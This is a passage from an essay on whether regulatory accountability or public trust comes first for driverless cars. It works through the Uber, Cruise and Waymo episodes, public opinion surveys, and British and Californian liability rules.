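These models can show what is required to start with trust or with accountability, but not which came first in any real city. In the taxi model, enough inspection secures compliance even without trust. If the regulator ignores reports, no amount of trust will secure compliance. This seems to favour starting with accountability.

However, that conclusion assumes that inspectors can find most violations if they try hard enough. They may be unable to, as with the remote operator who had learned to ignore a routine warning. If inspectors' chance of detecting a violation could never exceed 0.15, at least a sixth of witnesses would have to report before the firm complied, so the regulator would need some trust from the start. Within the same firm, it may therefore be right to start with enforcement for collisions that cameras record and with trust for near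 misses that only the staff know about.

The models also assume that firms care only about money and don't lobby for weaker rules, and that most players have accurate information about one another. Their biggest limitation is that the results depend on numbers that someone would have to measure. Gonçalves and colleagues estimated how reporting affects offending, but they studied crimes against people who feared deportation, a very different setting from taxis. A city could estimate how inspections affect reporting by comparing the near misses in the cars' own logs with those that people report, before and after it changes the number of inspections. It would need to compare its results with those of a similar city that made no change, and to use logs that the firms could not edit.

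## Driverless cars as a test of both directions

Without such a study, the best evidence from driverless cars comes from three American episodes, involving Uber in 2018, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026. The cars' driving performance, the company's accountability and public opinion did not change together, so each needs to be tracked separately.

If accountability produces public trust, people should have become less afraid of driverless cars after regulators punished Cruise. If accountability depends on public trust, regulators should have struggled to act at all, since most Americans were wary of the cars throughout.

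### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was watching television on a phone.

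In March 2019, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, 2019). A grand jury charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash* adds that Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. The family therefore got compensation without a trial in which Uber would have had to explain its conduct.

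The fullest public account of Uber's role came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), appeared 20 months after the crash. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. The criminal courts dealt only with the driver, a pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

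Uber did suffer consequences for the fatal crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days later, and the company sold its self-driving division in 2020. But the governor had welcomed the tests with very few rules, so Uber had to answer to almost no one before the crash.

AAA, the American motoring association, surveyed drivers the month after the crash and found that 73% would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% in late 2017. Each survey included about a thousand people, so the rise is probably too large to be chance, and the crash is the obvious explanation. However, the figure had fallen 15 points during 2017, from 78%, without any comparably prominent event. Some people may also have been reacting to the death of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in California, five days after Herzberg died.

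Prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge Uber, so the rise cannot be a response to the company escaping prosecution. AAA's next figure, 71% in January 2019, also predates that decision. The AAA surveys therefore measured, at most, how a death affects trust.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, which dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

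Cruise staff met officials from the California DMV the next day. According to a law firm that Cruise later hired, the staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it. They meant to rely on a video of the crash to show it, but connection problems may have stopped the officials from seeing the whole video. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later.

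Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties, a small sum for a company on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. It paid $112,500 to settle with the state commission that licenses taxi services, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. Losing the permit did far more damage. GM closed the taxi service in December 2024, but it blamed the cost of expanding and the competition, so the suspension may not have been decisive.

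Nobody outside the company could tell whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an insurer-funded safety research body, counted 50 Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. The researchers could not calculate a crash rate, because companies must report their crashes but not their miles. Cruise therefore lost its permit largely over its account of one crash, which a human driver had started.

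This is the best support in the three episodes for the view that accountability depends on trust, but the trust involved was the DMV's in Cruise. The DMV relied on the company to describe the crash, and for more than a week it did not know the worst part. The process recovered because a second agency had a fuller account. As one would expect from Shapiro's argument about overlapping guardians, a regulator does not need to trust a firm as much when somebody else can check the same facts.

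The public seems to have hardly reacted. In AAA's surveys, 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in January 2023 and 66% in January 2024. The crash may have increased fear while the punishment reduced it by about as much, or most people outside San Francisco may never have heard about either. We cannot tell which from a national average.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has the best measured safety record of any driverless taxi service. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common.

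The independent study by IIHS also found that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than human drivers, with 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The reduction in police-reported crashes varied by city. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small. The researchers still depended on Waymo for the mileage data, which it provides voluntarily.

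Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national average rate, human driving over the same distance would have led to only about three deaths. The figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles, and that is where its cars had problems.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit, but it suspended freeway rides in its other markets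 too.

This was the second such halt of the year. Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide after similar incidents in May and began to return in late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In June it also recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the risk of driving into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The corrections did not work well enough. A recall filing described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) lists eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6, and three more cars entered closed lanes three days later.

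Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One of the problems still had no fix at the end of November.

The ban and the crash record are compatible. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so 11 incidents in under six weeks is about one for every 250,000 rides, although only some of those rides used freeways. A passenger could ride every day for decades without seeing one. She can learn from her own rides how the car handles ordinary streets, but only somebody who sees reports from the whole fleet can notice a rare fault that might kill a road worker. Well-calibrated trust in Waymo would have been high on city streets and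 lower near closed freeway lanes.

The regulator also acted earlier than in the other episodes. Arizona suspended Uber after a death and California suspended Cruise after a serious injury, but the DMV restricted Waymo before anyone was hurt. It removed only the part of the service that had gone wrong. Passengers lose less from a narrow restriction like this than from a full suspension, so a regulator can impose it on weaker evidence.

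### Whether the public trusts the cars too little

Public opinion does not match the crash record. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 7% would be very or extremely comfortable. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, adds that 40% of people who had ridden in one were very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. Riding may have reassured the first group, but people who are comfortable with the idea are also more likely to ride.

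Someone can feel uncomfortable on an aeroplane while knowing that it is very safe. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 American adults in May, measured beliefs about safety more directly. 65% said a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and 7% said a driverless car was. For a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the figures were 61% and 11%. If people had Waymo's cars on city streets in mind, most of them were probably wrong, which looks like under-trust.

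But the question was about driverless cars in general, and as Cruise shows, one company's record is weak evidence about another's. Most people also had little evidence to go on. In the same poll, 59% said that there were no driverless taxis where they lived. The best-known safety figures come from a company that sells rides, and the IIHS study appeared in July, after both surveys. It is cautious, and hardly irrational, to assume that a new machine is worse than a human driver until somebody independent has checked.

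Experts quoted in the press are less confident than the headline figure suggests. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so miles driven in earlier years may not reflect how its current cars drive. He also thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about what their cars can't do, including how much they rely on remote staff.

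Pedestrians have a further reason to object because they never agreed to the risk. In the YouGov poll, 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their city or town and 31% supported it. Lack of choice does not seem to make people feel less safe, since about as many said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian among driverless cars (62%) as said they would feel unsafe as a passenger in one (61%). It may still make them think the company had no right to expose them to the danger, but a question about feeling safe would not measure this.

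Some opposition to driverless cars is unrelated to how they drive. In a survey question about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% of respondents chose job losses for human drivers, the same share that chose technical malfunctions.

Americans probably underestimate how well the best driverless cars handle ordinary streets, but not all of the 71% who would be uncomfortable are making that mistake. Better crash statistics from a source with no financial interest might persuade those who doubt the cars' safety.

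### Who answers under the law

In the YouGov poll, 71% of people wanted more regulation of driverless cars, and 40% named confusion about liability after accidents as a disadvantage of driverless taxis. Britain has gone further than most countries in trying to remove that confusion. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for what.

Under the Act, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. A person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is called the *user-in-charge*. They cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, but they remain responsible for things like insurance and must take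 over if the car gives them proper warning. On journeys without a user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

The regulator can fine these companies, order them to put things right, or suspend an authorisation. Companies also commit a crime if they withhold safety information or give false information, and senior managers can be liable too. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to find out how to prevent them, not to assign blame. An older law, from 2018, makes the insurer compensate people injured by a self-driving car, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

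The Act's information offence covers conduct like Cruise's silence about the dragging. If the Act had applied in the United States, the company could have faced prosecution however well its car had driven. The Act would have done less for Vasquez, because its immunity protects users of authorised cars. Uber's was a test car that needed constant supervision, so Vasquez would probably still have counted as the driver.

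In the taxi city from earlier sections, the British rules would make the firm, as the licensed operator, answer to the regulator for how its remote staff work. The pedestrian would have no claim on the insurer, since the car did not injure her. But an inspector could investigate the near miss without having to decide whether the remote operator was to blame, which might make that person more candid.

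California reaches some of the same results through permits:

| Question | Britain, under the 2024 Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for how the car drives? | The authorised self-driving entity | The manufacturer that holds the permit |
| What happens after a traffic violation? | The regulator can fine the company or restrict the authorisation | Police send the manufacturer a notice, and the DMV investigates |
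| What if a company hides safety information? | It commits a specific crime | The DMV can suspend its permit, and general laws on false statements may apply |
| Who looks for lessons without assigning blame? | Dedicated inspectors | No dedicated state body, though the NTSB investigates some crashes |

In both places, a company may have to prove that it has fixed a problem before it gets its permission back. The Associated Press reports that California's freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The company holds most of the evidence, so if the DMV had to prove that the cars were still dangerous, Waymo would gain by sharing as little as possible.

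The British Act also sets a demanding standard by requiring authorised cars to be at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers. Waymo's 82% figure compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and the company says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers alone. Waymo's cars may well meet the British standard, but the 82% figure is not enough to show that they do.

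Passing the law has not made the British public comfortable. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. This is weak evidence against the idea that accountability produces trust, because the government did not plan to bring the whole Act into force until the second half of 2027. Few Britons can have seen it used, so for most of them it resembles the promises in the Belgian experiments, which also did little for trust.

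### Whether one change caused another

The American episodes give little support to the prediction that punishing a company reassures the public. Cruise received much harsher treatment than Uber, but in both cases fear fell by only two points in the next AAA survey, which could easily be chance. The share of drivers who were afraid had already jumped from 55% in early 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before the Cruise crash, and that rise was bigger than the one after Herzberg's death. If opinion can move that far without any of these episodes, we can learn very little from a small change after one of them.

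Surveys from 2018 and 2026 do not show how much fear of driverless cars changed over eight years of better driving, because they put different questions to different groups. In 2018, AAA asked drivers whether they would be afraid, and 73% said they would. Pew Research Center (2026) asked all adults "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" and found that 71% were uncomfortable, with 43% choosing "not at all comfortable" and 28% "not too comfortable". Fear has fallen by 30 points if only the "not at all comfortable" group would have told AAA that they were afraid, but by two points if both groups would have.

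Much else changed between 2018 and 2026. Driverless cars went from prototypes with a person behind the wheel to a taxi service in several cities, and people heard a great deal about other kinds of AI. Comparing regions does not isolate the cause either. In the YouGov poll, 22% of people in the West were very worried about driverless cars, against 44% in the Northeast. The West has more of the taxis and includes California, which has an active regulator. Westerners may be calmer because they have seen the cars work, because they know that somebody is checking them, or because they already liked new technology.

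Three episodes would be too few to draw a conclusion from, even with perfect polls. They involve different companies, regulators and kinds of harm, and they are well known because something went wrong. A company that behaved well under a strict regulator for years would not have produced an episode.

The evidence is somewhat better on whether accountability needs public trust, because one clear exception is enough to refute the claim that trust is always necessary. Most Americans distrusted driverless cars in 2023 and in 2026, and the DMV still suspended Cruise and restricted Waymo. Holding the makers of driverless cars to account therefore does not require public trust in the cars. Distrust may have helped by giving officials a political reason to act. None of these polls measured public trust in the DMV itself, so the episodes do not show that the DMV could act without it.

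Waymo's return to the freeways could provide a better test. In California the company has to satisfy the DMV first, while in Phoenix, Miami and Austin it stopped voluntarily and can apparently decide when to resume. Researchers could survey the same people in each place before and after the cars return, asking how much they trust the cars, Waymo and their state's regulator. If accountability produces trust, trust in the cars should rise more in California, at least among people who know that the DMV checked. The comparison would be imperfect, because the incidents that led to the ban happened in California and people there probably remember them better.
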